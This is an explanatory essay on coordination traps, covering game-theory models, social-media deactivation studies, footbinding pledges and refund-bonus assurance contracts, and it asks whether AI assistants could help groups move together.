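# Can AI assistants help groups escape equilibria nobody wants?

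## What it means for a group to be stuck

A group is stuck when its members would gladly leave an arrangement together but none of them will leave on their own. The arrangement can be a social media platform, an office where everyone works late because everyone else does, or an awkward spelling rule. Philosophers have written about such situations since at least David Hume in 1739, and economists later studied them with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. AI assistants can increasingly send messages, compare offers and make agreements for their users, so they might be able to arrange the joint move. Whether they can depends on what keeps the group stuck, which can be any of several quite different things.

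### A hundred students and a platform

Suppose that 100 students use the same platform, and each would prefer a rival one if enough of the others switched too. A student who switches gets 10 if at least 60 students switch, including her. If fewer switch, she loses 5, because she has cut herself off from her friends to join a platform that too few people use. A student who stays gets 0.

If everyone stays, a student who leaves alone loses 5, so she stays. If everyone leaves, a student who goes back alone gives up 10 and gets 0, so she doesn't go back. Both patterns are therefore equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing alone (game theorists usually say "Nash equilibrium", after the mathematician John Nash). No split between the two is an equilibrium. If 30 students leave, each of them loses 5 and would rather go back. If 80 leave, each of the 20 who stayed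 would gain 10 by following.

"All stay" is also an unwanted equilibrium, or trap, because the students would swap it for "all leave" if they could move together. People can be caught in a trap without being foolish. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises the economist Brian Arthur's explanation of how markets get trapped this way. Once an inferior product has many users, it serves the next customer better than a superior rival would, partly because so many other people use it.

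Let p be the probability a student assigns to at least 59 others leaving, which would make 60 with her. Her expected value from leaving is 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, which is greater than the 0 she gets by staying only if p is greater than 1/3. These payoffs already include her dislike of the platform, so her decision depends only on what she expects the others to do.

A one-in-three chance is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose she has no idea what her classmates will do and treats each of them as an independent coin toss. The chance that 59 or more of the 99 leave is then under 4 per cent, and leaving would make her about 4.5 worse off on average. She would have to put each classmate's chance of leaving at around 57 per cent before going became worthwhile, so quite small changes in what the students believe about one another can flip the whole group. But she could also express having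 no idea by treating every number of leavers from 0 to 99 as equally likely. The chance that at least 59 leave is then 41 per cent, and she should go.

Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. A hunter should therefore go for the stag only if he thinks the probability that his partner will do so is above 3/4. The game is also called an assurance game, because a hunter who is sure his partner will go for the stag does best by joining him. The philosopher Brian Skyrms adds in *The Stag Hunt* that the hunters face the same problem if a hare hunter does slightly better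 when the other is after the stag. The same holds for the students. If those who stayed behind got 3 once 60 had left, a student who was sure the others would leave would still join them, because leaving would be worth 10. She would choose to stay only if staying were worth more than that.

### When staying behind pays more

Now suppose the company running the platform gets worried once 60 students have left and offers the rest a much better service. Those who stay get 12 if at least 60 have left and 0 otherwise. Those who leave get the same payoffs as before.

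All 100 leaving is no longer an equilibrium, because any one of them could go back and get 12 instead of 10. Exactly 60 leaving is an equilibrium. If one of the 60 returns, only 59 are out, so the company has no reason to improve and she gets 0 instead of 10. If one of the 40 who stayed leaves, she gets 10 instead of 12. All 100 staying is still an equilibrium, for the same reason as before.

This group does better if exactly 60 leave than if everyone does. The 60 are as well off as they would be if everyone left, and the other 40 are better off, for a total of 1,080 against 1,000. But everybody would like to be one of the 40. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure as a "voter's dilemma", in which a supporter's vote matters only if her side is exactly one short without it. Even if a student here is certain that the total will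 not fall short, she will leave only if she thinks there is more than one chance in six that exactly 59 others will. If she treats her classmates as independent and equally likely to leave, that chance never rises above about 8 per cent, however likely she thinks each is to leave. So she stays, and if the others reason as she does, nobody leaves.

This is a free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines it as a case where each person's incentive not to contribute puts the joint production of some good at risk, and contrasts it with a coordination problem, where people lack information but their interests do not conflict. If a student is truthfully told that 80 of her classmates are leaving, and she believes it, she leaves too in the coordination version but stays in the free-riding version.

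The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma if we also suppose that the company improves its service as soon as 59 *other* students have left, so that no student's own departure can affect whether the service improves.

| What one student gets | Fewer than 59 others leave | Exactly 59 others leave | 60 or more others leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves (every version) | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays, coordination version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
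| Stays, free-riding version | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Stays, prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In the bottom row, staying beats leaving in every column, so "all stay" is now the only equilibrium. The original prisoner's dilemma story has the same structure. A prosecutor puts two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal that makes confessing better for him whatever his accomplice does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Assurance can't change the students' equilibrium. If ninety-nine of them sincerely promise to leave, the hundredth learns only that she can get 12 by staying. She needs a different kind of reason to leave, such as a fine for breaking her own promise. A fine of 3 would reduce the 12 to 9, and she would then leave with the rest. In the coordination version, believable promises work without a fine, because a student who believes the others will leave already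 wants to leave too.

Peña and Nöldeke (2023) complain in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* that writers use these labels inconsistently once there are more than two players. The payoffs are a safer guide than the name. Real groups are also likely to be mixed, with some members who would gladly follow the crowd and others who would rather be left behind with the better service.

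### Four obstacles to moving

Hume described most of this with an example about a meadow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on free riding. Two neighbours can agree to drain the meadow because each can easily learn what the other thinks and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can't reach such an agreement, because they find it hard to "concert so complicated a design" and each looks for a way to "lay the whole burden on others". The 100 students face four difficulties.

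They may not know what the others want. Each student sees 99 classmates using the platform every day, which is how contented users behave and also how trapped ones do. (Economists have tried to measure which of the two describes students on social media.)

Fear of going first can also keep a group stuck. Even if everyone knows the discontent is widespread, the first student to leave bears the loss of 5 until 59 others have followed. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people differ in how many others must act before they will join in. Hila illustrates his idea with a party where nobody is dancing yet. One guest is willing to dance alone, another will join if one person is dancing, a third if a few are, and so the floor fills. The students in the example don't differ in this way, since each of them needs 59 companions. A real class would probably contain a few enthusiasts, but the movement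 can still stall at a size where nobody else is ready to join.

A group whose members are willing and brave enough to move can still be stuck if they haven't agreed on when to move or where to go. Suppose a platform needs 60 students to be worth having. If 50 students move to one rival platform and 50 to another, all of them lose 5. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an interview with Yascha Mounk, gave the example of Sweden's change from driving on the left to driving on the right, which worked because everyone switched at once on a day they all knew. Sweden had only one other side of the road to choose, so students have a harder task if they want to move together but prefer different rival platforms.

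The last obstacle is the temptation to free-ride, which is absent from the coordination version. Better information will not remove this temptation and may make it worse.

### Why it may not be enough that everyone knows

Suppose somebody removes the first obstacle by sending every student a private, truthful message saying that at least 60 of them would leave if enough others did. They all know this now, but they may well stay, because a student who has read the message cannot tell whether anyone else has. If the others have not read it, they will stay, and she will lose 5 if she leaves.

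The message doesn't create common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) begins with a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, each of them knows that the others know it too.

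The game theorist Michael Chwe built a model in which this gap alone keeps people at home, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it in the same entry. Four people, Ann, Bea, Cal and Dan, are each willing to join a revolt if at least three take part. They are arranged in a square in that order, and each knows that both neighbours are willing but knows nothing about the person opposite. Ann knows that she, Bea and Dan are willing, which makes three. But for all Ann knows, Cal is unwilling, and then Bea, who knows nothing about Dan, could count only on Ann and would stay at home. So Ann stays at home. The other three reason in the same way and nobody revolts, although each of the four knows that enough people are willing. If Ann, Bea and Cal can all talk to one another, those three revolt.

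Sending more messages does not close the gap, at least in theory. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) illustrates this with two friends who are climbing a mountain by different routes, have split the camping equipment between them, and see a storm coming. One texts that they should meet at the base. The other confirms, but she cannot be sure that he received her reply. If he did not, he may go on to the top so as not to leave her there alone. If he does receive it and confirms that he has, he cannot be sure that his confirmation reached her. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved that perfectly rational players in an e-mail game of this kind act as if they had exchanged no messages.

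People often try to coordinate without the shared knowledge that strict reasoning requires. Bolander and his colleagues had 802 participants play a game in which two workers arrive ten minutes apart and would like to have coffee together in the canteen, but only if both arrive before nine. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, they incur a very heavy penalty. Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague arriving at 9:00, who has to go straight to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague arriving at 8:50, who may choose the office for that reason, and so on back to the earliest arrival time. If everyone reasoned strictly, they would go to the office every day. The participants kept trying for the canteen even when they had very little shared knowledge, and even after they had been penalized for earlier mismatches.

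Such optimism sometimes works. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) advised pairs of players to choose the option that was best for both, and varied how much each player knew about what the other had been told. Coordination improved even when both players received the advice without learning what the other had been told. Under some conditions, players coordinated better when each also knew that the other had received the advice than when it was full common knowledge, which the experimenters had not expected.

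Other experiments found that people were much more likely to try to cooperate when they had common knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues cast participants as butchers and bakers who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together for a larger one. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15 per cent tried to work together when they knew of the opportunity only privately, about 50 per cent when they also knew something about what their partner knew, and 85 per cent when a loudspeaker announced it to both.

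Together, the experiments suggest that common knowledge helps a great deal but isn't strictly required. This fits the students' case, where a student needs only a probability above 1/3 that the exodus is on for leaving to be worthwhile. Theorists call a weaker form of common knowledge "common p-belief", which means that everyone thinks a fact is at least p likely, thinks it at least p likely that everyone else does, and so on. If the students have common p-belief that the exodus is on, with p above 1/3, then leaving is worthwhile for each of them provided the others act on the same belief. The philosopher Harvey Lederman goes further and argues that people never attain common knowledge in the strict sense and coordinate well enough without it. However, these experiments mostly concerned pairs, and getting 60 people out of 100 to trust one another's expectations is presumably harder.

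In practice, people seem to infer common knowledge from whether an event is public, without working through each layer of belief. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos in which two guards saw a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or each from behind a bookshelf. They asked whether one could credit the guards with a belief about each other's beliefs 18 layers deep, far more than anybody can hold in mind. When the guards had seen each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 17.5 per cent when each guard had watched from hiding. The students on their platform are more like the neighbours in another of the paper's examples, who all see an act of vandalism through gaps in their curtains. Posting a count of willing students where every student can see the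 others reading it may do more than sending the same figure in a hundred private messages.

### Which obstacles, and for whom

An AI assistant could in principle work on all four obstacles. It could ask the students privately what they want, publish the total to all of them at once, and propose a day and a destination. If it had some power to bind its users, it could also hold them to their promises. People have long had tools for parts of this work, such as assurance contracts, which bind signers only if enough others sign. So the question is which obstacles an assistant could remove that a noticeboard, a petition or a contract could not, and whether it could do so in groups whose members free-ride as well as in groups whose members lack only confidence in one another.

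Hila argues that reliance on AI can itself become a trap, because each user saves effort by not checking what the system produces while the standards of evidence they all share decline. This argument rests on a theoretical model, not measurements. A more familiar worry is that helping a group escape may harm people outside it. The two robbers in their cells are also stuck in the sense defined here, and the bank they robbed has good reason to want them to stay stuck. An assistant that could help the students leave their platform could presumably also help the robbers keep silent.

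## Telling a trap from a disagreement

The 100 students in the example are assumed to want to leave their platform. In a real class, somebody would have to find out, and asking each student two questions would tell them most of what they need to know. Would she stay if everyone else stayed? Would she prefer that everyone left, including her? A student who says yes to both is trapped, while one who says yes only to the first likes the platform. A class with many students of the second kind has a disagreement, which better coordination will not resolve.

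### Pricing TikTok with and without everyone else

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students roughly these questions and attached money to the answers. Their final TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and their Instagram sample had 235 users and 25 non-users.

Each student user first named the payment she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. She then named her price for doing so if the researchers had also offered money to all the other participating students at her university. Finally, she chose between shutting down all the participating students' accounts, including her own, and leaving them all active. If she chose the shutdown, her price for it was negative, and the researchers measured it by offering her various sums to keep everyone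 online and seeing how much she would turn down.

| Average price for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, others carry on | $55 | $47 |
| Own account, others have offers too | $39 | $37 |
| All participants' accounts, users' answers | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participants' accounts, with non-users' answers | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have given up $24 to make everybody quit. Non-users would have given up $65 on average. The overall average of −$43 depends on the share of non-users in the sample. They made up nearly half of it, but only about a third of the students who started the survey. Weighting them at a third would put the average closer to −$38.

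The first price carried real stakes. A computer would draw a random offer, and a student who won a lottery would receive it if it was higher than her stated price, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The collective choice was much less likely to take effect. The researchers told students that they would run a mass deactivation at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students, and that one randomly chosen student would decide for everyone. They didn't reach that share anywhere, so no mass deactivation took place, and Bursztyn and colleagues concede that the design may come close to deception. Still, students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a mass deactivation at 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no fonder of the platform than the rest.

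The negative prices don't seem to come from how the question was asked. Another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps, and on average they wanted about $17 to accept a collective shutdown.

### Who is trapped, and by what

Not every user wanted TikTok gone, even though the average price was −$24. When no money was on offer either way, 60 per cent of TikTok users chose the shutdown and 40 per cent refused it. The median price was only −$10. The Instagram result is less certain, since only 46 per cent of users chose the shutdown and the median user wanted $10 to accept it. The average of −$6 comes from 235 people whose answers had a standard deviation of about $106. That gives a standard error of about $7, so the true average could easily be zero or above.

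The answer also depends on which alternative people have in mind. When the researchers asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 57 per cent of all respondents said yes for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram, compared with 5 per cent for maps. Among users alone, the shares were 33 per cent for TikTok and 57 per cent for Instagram. Nearly twice as many TikTok users wanted their whole campus to take a month off the app as wanted to live in a world without it.

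These students were also unusually willing to deactivate their accounts, since only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent would still have preferred a world without Instagram.

People who kept using an app they wished did not exist most often cited fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of the Instagram users and 40 per cent of the TikTok users mentioned. But 33 per cent of the TikTok group mentioned addiction and 31 per cent entertainment. When the researchers asked the same TikTok users how they would feel if they alone left, 33 per cent said it would hardly affect them and 17 per cent expected to benefit. Other people's presence probably isn't what keeps the users who gave those two answers on the app. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media*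 (2026) describes a companion study in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute about one-third of social media use to addiction. A student who can't put her phone down needs help keeping her own resolution, whether or not her friends leave.

Some students whom others trap would not leave just because the others did. They are in the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, not the coordination version. Bursztyn (2025) listed a plan to count the two kinds separately in the study's entry in a public trial registry. About 72 per cent of TikTok users still wanted payment to leave when the others had offers too, and 60 per cent wanted everyone off, so at least 32 per cent must have given both answers. The same calculation for Instagram gives a minimum of 15 per cent. Some of these students may have doubted that the others would really go, and their friends elsewhere would have stayed online.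 But Bursztyn and colleagues warn that coordination alone may not be enough to free people.

In their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. Besides taxes, rules on platform design and legal restrictions for children, their remedies include voluntary coordination, such as students agreeing to stay off social media at certain hours. Some of the economists have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They call it an open question whether many people will take it up.

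One trial suggests that many students will agree to limit TikTok and Instagram, but that doing so may not change much because most of the time saved may go to similar apps. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues followed more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates who limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, the students spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. The trial had no randomised control group, so something else may explain part of the shift.

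### When only some want to leave

Suppose 60 of the 100 students would gain 10 each by moving, while the other 40 love the old platform and would lose 20 each once their friends had gone. The threshold is 60, so the 60 can leave without the others' agreement. They would gain 600 in total, and the others would lose 800. The 60 were in a trap, but the class as a whole was not. If the 40 would lose only 5 each, or 200 in total, the 60 could compensate them and still gain 400.

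The design of the TikTok study hid this problem. The researchers promised to pay every other student exactly what that student required to deactivate, so the one who chose the shutdown had no losers to worry about. In a real exit, nobody would make those payments. The shutdown that 60 per cent of students chose also covered the 40 per cent who would have refused it, so the 60 per cent couldn't achieve it just by quitting themselves. They would need the other students' consent, or a rule that binds those students without it.

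### Misjudging, hiding and disagreeing

A group may stay in an equilibrium because its members wrongly believe that few others share their private views, which *Modelling social norms* calls pluralistic ignorance. Members may also know what others think but publicly express a view they don't hold, to avoid the consequences of saying what they think. The paper calls this preference falsification. Or the members may simply disagree about whether to leave.

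The three can look identical from outside. To separate them, somebody could ask the 100 students openly whether they want to leave, ask them again in secret, and then ask each to guess the secret total. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Say openly that they want to leave | Say so in secret | Average guess at the secret total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They misjudge one another | 70 | 70 | 20 |
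| They hide their views | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| They disagree | 35 | 35 | 35 |

If the students misjudge one another, publishing the total may be enough. If they are hiding their views, an open survey does harm, because students who read that only 10 want to leave may start to believe it. They need a safe way to speak, such as a pledge that keeps names secret until enough people have signed. If they disagree, the count shows that only 35 want to leave when 60 are needed, and somebody would have to change minds before organising an exit.

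Real groups are likely to be mixtures, and people who hide their views will cause others to misjudge them. Bursztyn's registry entry lists no outcome for what students thought their classmates wanted, so the social media study doesn't show how much misjudgement helps keep students online.

### Foot-binding and female genital cutting

For centuries, Chinese families crippled their young daughters by binding their feet. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that this was a trap. Even parents who hated the practice kept it up, because they believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a proper husband. The Manchu dynasty tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed. From 1874, reformers founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons supplied the daughters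 with husbands. Once a society was large enough for its members' children to marry one another, a family gained by belonging even if everyone outside kept binding, and each new family widened the choice of spouses for the rest.

In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. One would expect such a fast collapse if families were mainly responding to what other families did. But alongside the pledges, reformers taught that binding was harmful and that the rest of the world did without it, and the new government banned it in 1912. Mackie answers that binding ended in the cities before the ban, and well before Chinese marriage modernised in other ways. That makes the pledges a plausible cause, but we cannot test whether binding would have ended without them.

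Mackie predicted that pledges could also help end female genital cutting, the removal or injury of parts of girls' external genitals for non-medical reasons. He later reported that villages in Senegal had independently come up with the same technique, and that it had succeeded in one of them, Malicounda. Development agencies built programmes around public declarations, at which families announce together that they will stop.

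*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory behind these programmes. In the theory's simplest form, a family gains b from a marriage and loses c by cutting, and two families can marry their children only if both cut or neither does. Families are then better off cutting whenever the share of families who cut is above (b + c)/2b. If b is 10 and c is 2, this tipping point is 60 per cent. The remaining families do best to start cutting if the share is above that point, and the practice dies out if it is below. The theory therefore predicts that communities will end up with cutting rates near 0 or 100 per cent.

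The researchers collected data on about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They did not trust parents to answer truthfully, since parents might guess that the questioner disapproved. Instead, doctors asked the girls during a routine medical exam, and photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, because families there put henna on a girl's feet when she undergoes cutting and at no other time in her early childhood. One community had a cutting rate of 100 per cent. The other 44 had a spread of lower rates, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't.

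Efferson and colleagues checked whether each community contained two separate marriage pools, one that cut girls and one that did not. They tested 2,260 adults' unspoken associations with cut and uncut girls. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one. The researchers also asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and in every community some said yes and some said no.

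These results are strong evidence against the idea that every family cuts only because the others do, but much weaker evidence against a mixed picture, in which some families value cutting for itself, perhaps for religious reasons or because they think it makes women feminine, while others go along for the sake of marriage. Such a community could settle at 40 per cent, with some families trapped and others content. Efferson and colleagues say they have not shown coordination to be irrelevant for every family, and data from one Sudanese state don't settle what happened in Senegal or China. Still, the results change what one should expect from a pledge. In a University of Zurich statement on the study, Vogt warned that a declaration might have little effect on families with private reasons for cutting. It might only gather those already inclined to stop.

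### A trap built in a laboratory

In the field it is hard to know what people really want. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) avoided this problem in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* by using payments to set participants' preferences. They divided 1,020 participants into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each round everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one and in random order, participants' payoffs changed to favour green, until nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole society changed colour. Participants paid a penalty when their partner chose the other colour, and the penalty grew with the number of people in the society choosing that colour, so the first to switch paid the most. Everyone knew how preferences were changing, which ruled out misjudging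 them as the main cause of any delay.

Each society had a tipping threshold, the share of people who must switch before the rest gain by following. It equals 0.5 − 0.5b/p, where b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty. If b is about a seventh of p, the threshold is 43 per cent. The researchers' model predicted that societies with a threshold above 35 per cent would rarely change.

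In six societies with a threshold of 43 per cent, the share of people choosing green never rose above 20 per cent. When the researchers lowered the threshold, either to 30 per cent by raising the benefit or to 23 per cent by cutting the penalty, 11 of 12 societies changed. Ten of 12 also changed with the threshold still at 43 per cent, when the researchers either gave participants precise information about what most people preferred or held a poll once a clear majority wanted green.

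In another six societies the members set the penalties themselves, and five stuck with blue. Andreoni and colleagues explain that people who still preferred blue began by punishing deviation heavily. Those who wanted green then punished it heavily too, to avoid the costs of a messy transition. An outsider who saw only the punishments would have concluded that these groups strongly preferred blue.

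The poll result is encouraging for AI assistants, which could easily run such polls. But the experimenters had made sure that almost everyone would come to want green, so the poll revealed broad support for it. The experiment also involved colours and small payments, and no participant had a private reason to be attached to blue.

### Before proposing an exit

An assistant that wanted to help the 100 students would need answers to several questions before it suggested a date.

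- What exactly would they be leaving for, and for how long? A month away from one app, a permanent move to a rival and life without social media may each have different supporters.
- How many want that particular change when they answer in secret and something depends on the answer?
- Would each of them still go if she knew that 59 others had already gone? Those who say no need a reason beyond assurance.
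- What do they believe their classmates would say?
- Is it other people who keep them there, or habit, or enjoyment?
- Who would be worse off, including people outside the class, and can the willing leave without them or make up their loss?

The assistant could ask all 100 students most of these questions in an afternoon, but it might not get honest answers. A student who hides her views from her classmates will also hide them from an assistant if she suspects it might pass them on.

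## Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

Suppose all 100 students have answered honestly and all want to move. Each may still stay because she is afraid of going first. An assurance contract removes that risk because it binds those who sign only if enough others sign by a deadline. The students could agree that if at least 60 of them sign by Friday, everyone who signed will leave on Monday, and otherwise nobody has to do anything. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter applies the same rule to money, so backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

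### Signing without risk

A student who signs gets 10 if at least 60 sign and 0 if fewer do. In the coordination version of the example, a student who doesn't sign gets 0 either way. So signing can't hurt a student, and it helps her whenever at least 59 others sign. Even a student who thinks each classmate is equally likely to go either way should sign, although without the contract she would stay.

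But signing gains her nothing if too few others sign. "Nobody signs" is still an equilibrium, and so is every other outcome with 58 signers or fewer, because no student can change the result alone. Signing also takes a little effort. If reading and signing the contract lowers a student's payoff by 0.1, she should do it only if she thinks the contract has more than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. That is a small chance, but if the whole class is sure the contract will fail, nobody will sign and it will fail.

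Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, found the same problem in contracts where people choose how much to pledge. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If both pledge nothing, neither gains by changing her pledge, because she would have to pay the full 1 alone. They argued that sensible people would still avoid this outcome. Neither neighbour has reason to pledge 0.6 or more, since the light isn't worth more than that to her. Each can therefore see that pledging 0.4 or less will never get the light built, so she may as well pledge more. If both reason this way, they pay for the light. But the argument assumes that each knows what the light is worth to the other, which Bagnoli and Lipman admit is a very strong assumption.

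### A bonus for failed attempts

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to remove the failing equilibria without relying on such reasoning. The sponsor pays a refund bonus to everyone who signs a contract that fails. Suppose a sponsor promises each student who signs a bonus of 1 if fewer than 60 sign.

| What one student gets | Fewer than 59 others sign | Exactly 59 others sign | 60 or more others sign |
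|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, no bonus | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Signs, bonus of 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Doesn't sign, coordination version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't sign, free-riding version | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In the coordination version, signing for the bonus beats not signing in every column. Signing is now a strictly dominant choice, meaning that it is best whatever the others do, and this gives the dominant assurance contract its name. A student no longer has to guess what her classmates will do. All 100 sign, the contract succeeds and the sponsor pays nothing. The bonus can be very small, as long as it is worth more than the effort of signing. (If a student who didn't sign could still follow the others a week later, she would also get 10 in the last column. Signing would then be only as good as waiting in that column, but still better in the other two.)

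The free-riding version is harder, because those who stay behind get 12 once 60 have left. Suppose only 30 students sign, so the contract fails. Any of the other 70 would have gained 1 by signing, so 30 signers can't be an equilibrium, and the same is true of any number up to 58. With 59 signers, one more student would gain 10 by signing, because her signature makes the contract succeed. Exactly 60 signers is an equilibrium, because exactly 60 leaving was already one without the contract. With 61 or more, any signer would do better by staying. The only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random therefore have exactly 60 signers. Tabarrok proved the general version of this result.

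The contract also helps in the prisoner's dilemma version, where sincere promises alone changed nothing. In that version, a student could get 12 by staying whenever 59 others left. Under the contract, those 59 leave only if a sixtieth signs, so her payoffs are the same as in the free-riding version. But if exactly 60 sign, a signer in the prisoner's dilemma who then breaks her word gets 12 instead of 10, so somebody has to enforce the contract. In the other two versions she would get 0, because her departure still matters.

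The sponsor could owe up to 59 if the contract falls one signature short, but owes nothing in any of these equilibria. Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance. A promise to repay depositors in full if there is a bank run can prevent the run, and then nobody has to pay.

This is less reassuring than it sounds in the free-riding version, because the contract doesn't determine which 60 students sign. If the students can't arrange who signs, each may sign with some probability. In one such equilibrium without a bonus, each student signs with a probability of about 59 per cent, and the contract succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 1, each signs with a probability of about 61 per cent, the contract succeeds about 62 per cent of the time, and the sponsor pays about 21 on average. Tabarrok's paper sets aside equilibria of this kind, but they seem closer to what happens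 when people try these contracts.

### What happened in the laboratory

The bonus experiments come from a small circle of economists that includes Tabarrok himself. The first, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), gave each contributor to a failed project a bonus proportional to her pledge. People responded to the bonus broadly as the theory predicted.

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas made the setting more like a real campaign. Groups of ten American students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. If they succeeded, each member received a private sum between 20 and 100, whether or not she had contributed. Members saw every pledge as it came in and could pledge as often as they liked, but they couldn't withdraw a pledge. The project was worth 600 to the group on average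 and always more than it cost, so the group was always better off funding it.

| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall when it failed | Average bonus bill, all campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Ordinary refunds weren't enough for most groups. In failed campaigns without a bonus, 22 per cent of members had pledged nothing, compared with 8 per cent in either bonus condition. Without a bonus, people also seemed to judge one another by their early pledges, and campaigns that started slowly usually failed.

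When all pledges earned a bonus, members could wait without losing it, and many campaigns were decided in a last-second rush that sometimes fell short. The funding gap typically took 110 of the 120 seconds to become small enough for a single member to profit from closing it. When only pledges in the first minute earned a bonus, this typically took 58 seconds. The early bonus also cost less than the bonus on all pledges, but its higher success rate could be due to chance.

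In these campaigns several people could share a shortfall, whereas each student in the free-riding version faces a yes-or-no choice. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas have also tested this structure, with a buyer who needs several owners to sell. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog where Tabarrok writes, summarises the experiment. In each round, owners decided whether to accept an offer that would take effect only if enough of them accepted. An owner who held out while the others sold could earn more than they did. By the second half of the sessions, owners made 35 per cent more sales with a refund bonus, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. This is the closest test of the free-riding version, and encouragingly, the benefit remained after people had had time to learn the game.

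Other economists have tested refunds without a bonus, with mixed results. Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, found that full refunds made groups more efficient when everyone contributed at once. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found that refund rules mattered "only a little". Almost all their groups reached the threshold, and contributions were only slightly higher with automatic refunds for failed attempts than with no refunds. Letting people choose afterwards whether to take their money back worked relatively poorly.

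The 2025 result doesn't contradict the bonus experiments, since Jacobson and Spraggon paid no bonuses. In their game, contributions also produced some benefit below the threshold, so a failed attempt wasn't a complete waste. And a rule can't do much to raise a success rate that is already close to 100 per cent. But their experiment suggests that refunds matter most when people have a lot to lose from a failed attempt. The students do, because if fewer than 60 move, each student who moves loses 5 and gets no benefit.

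### Who pays the bonus

A sponsor needs money to offer a bonus and may lose it. Cason and his colleagues argue that bonuses can pay for themselves, because a sponsor who keeps a margin on each funded project earns more when more projects succeed. Their 2021 figures support this only weakly. If the project costs 273 and the sponsor keeps the rest of the 300, the average return per campaign is 15.4 with no bonus, 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges and 16.4 with the early bonus. If the project costs 250, which leaves a larger margin, the returns are 25.4, 17.0 and 31.8. In both cases the sponsor earns less with the bonus on all pledges than with no bonus, and slightly more with the early bonus, though the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

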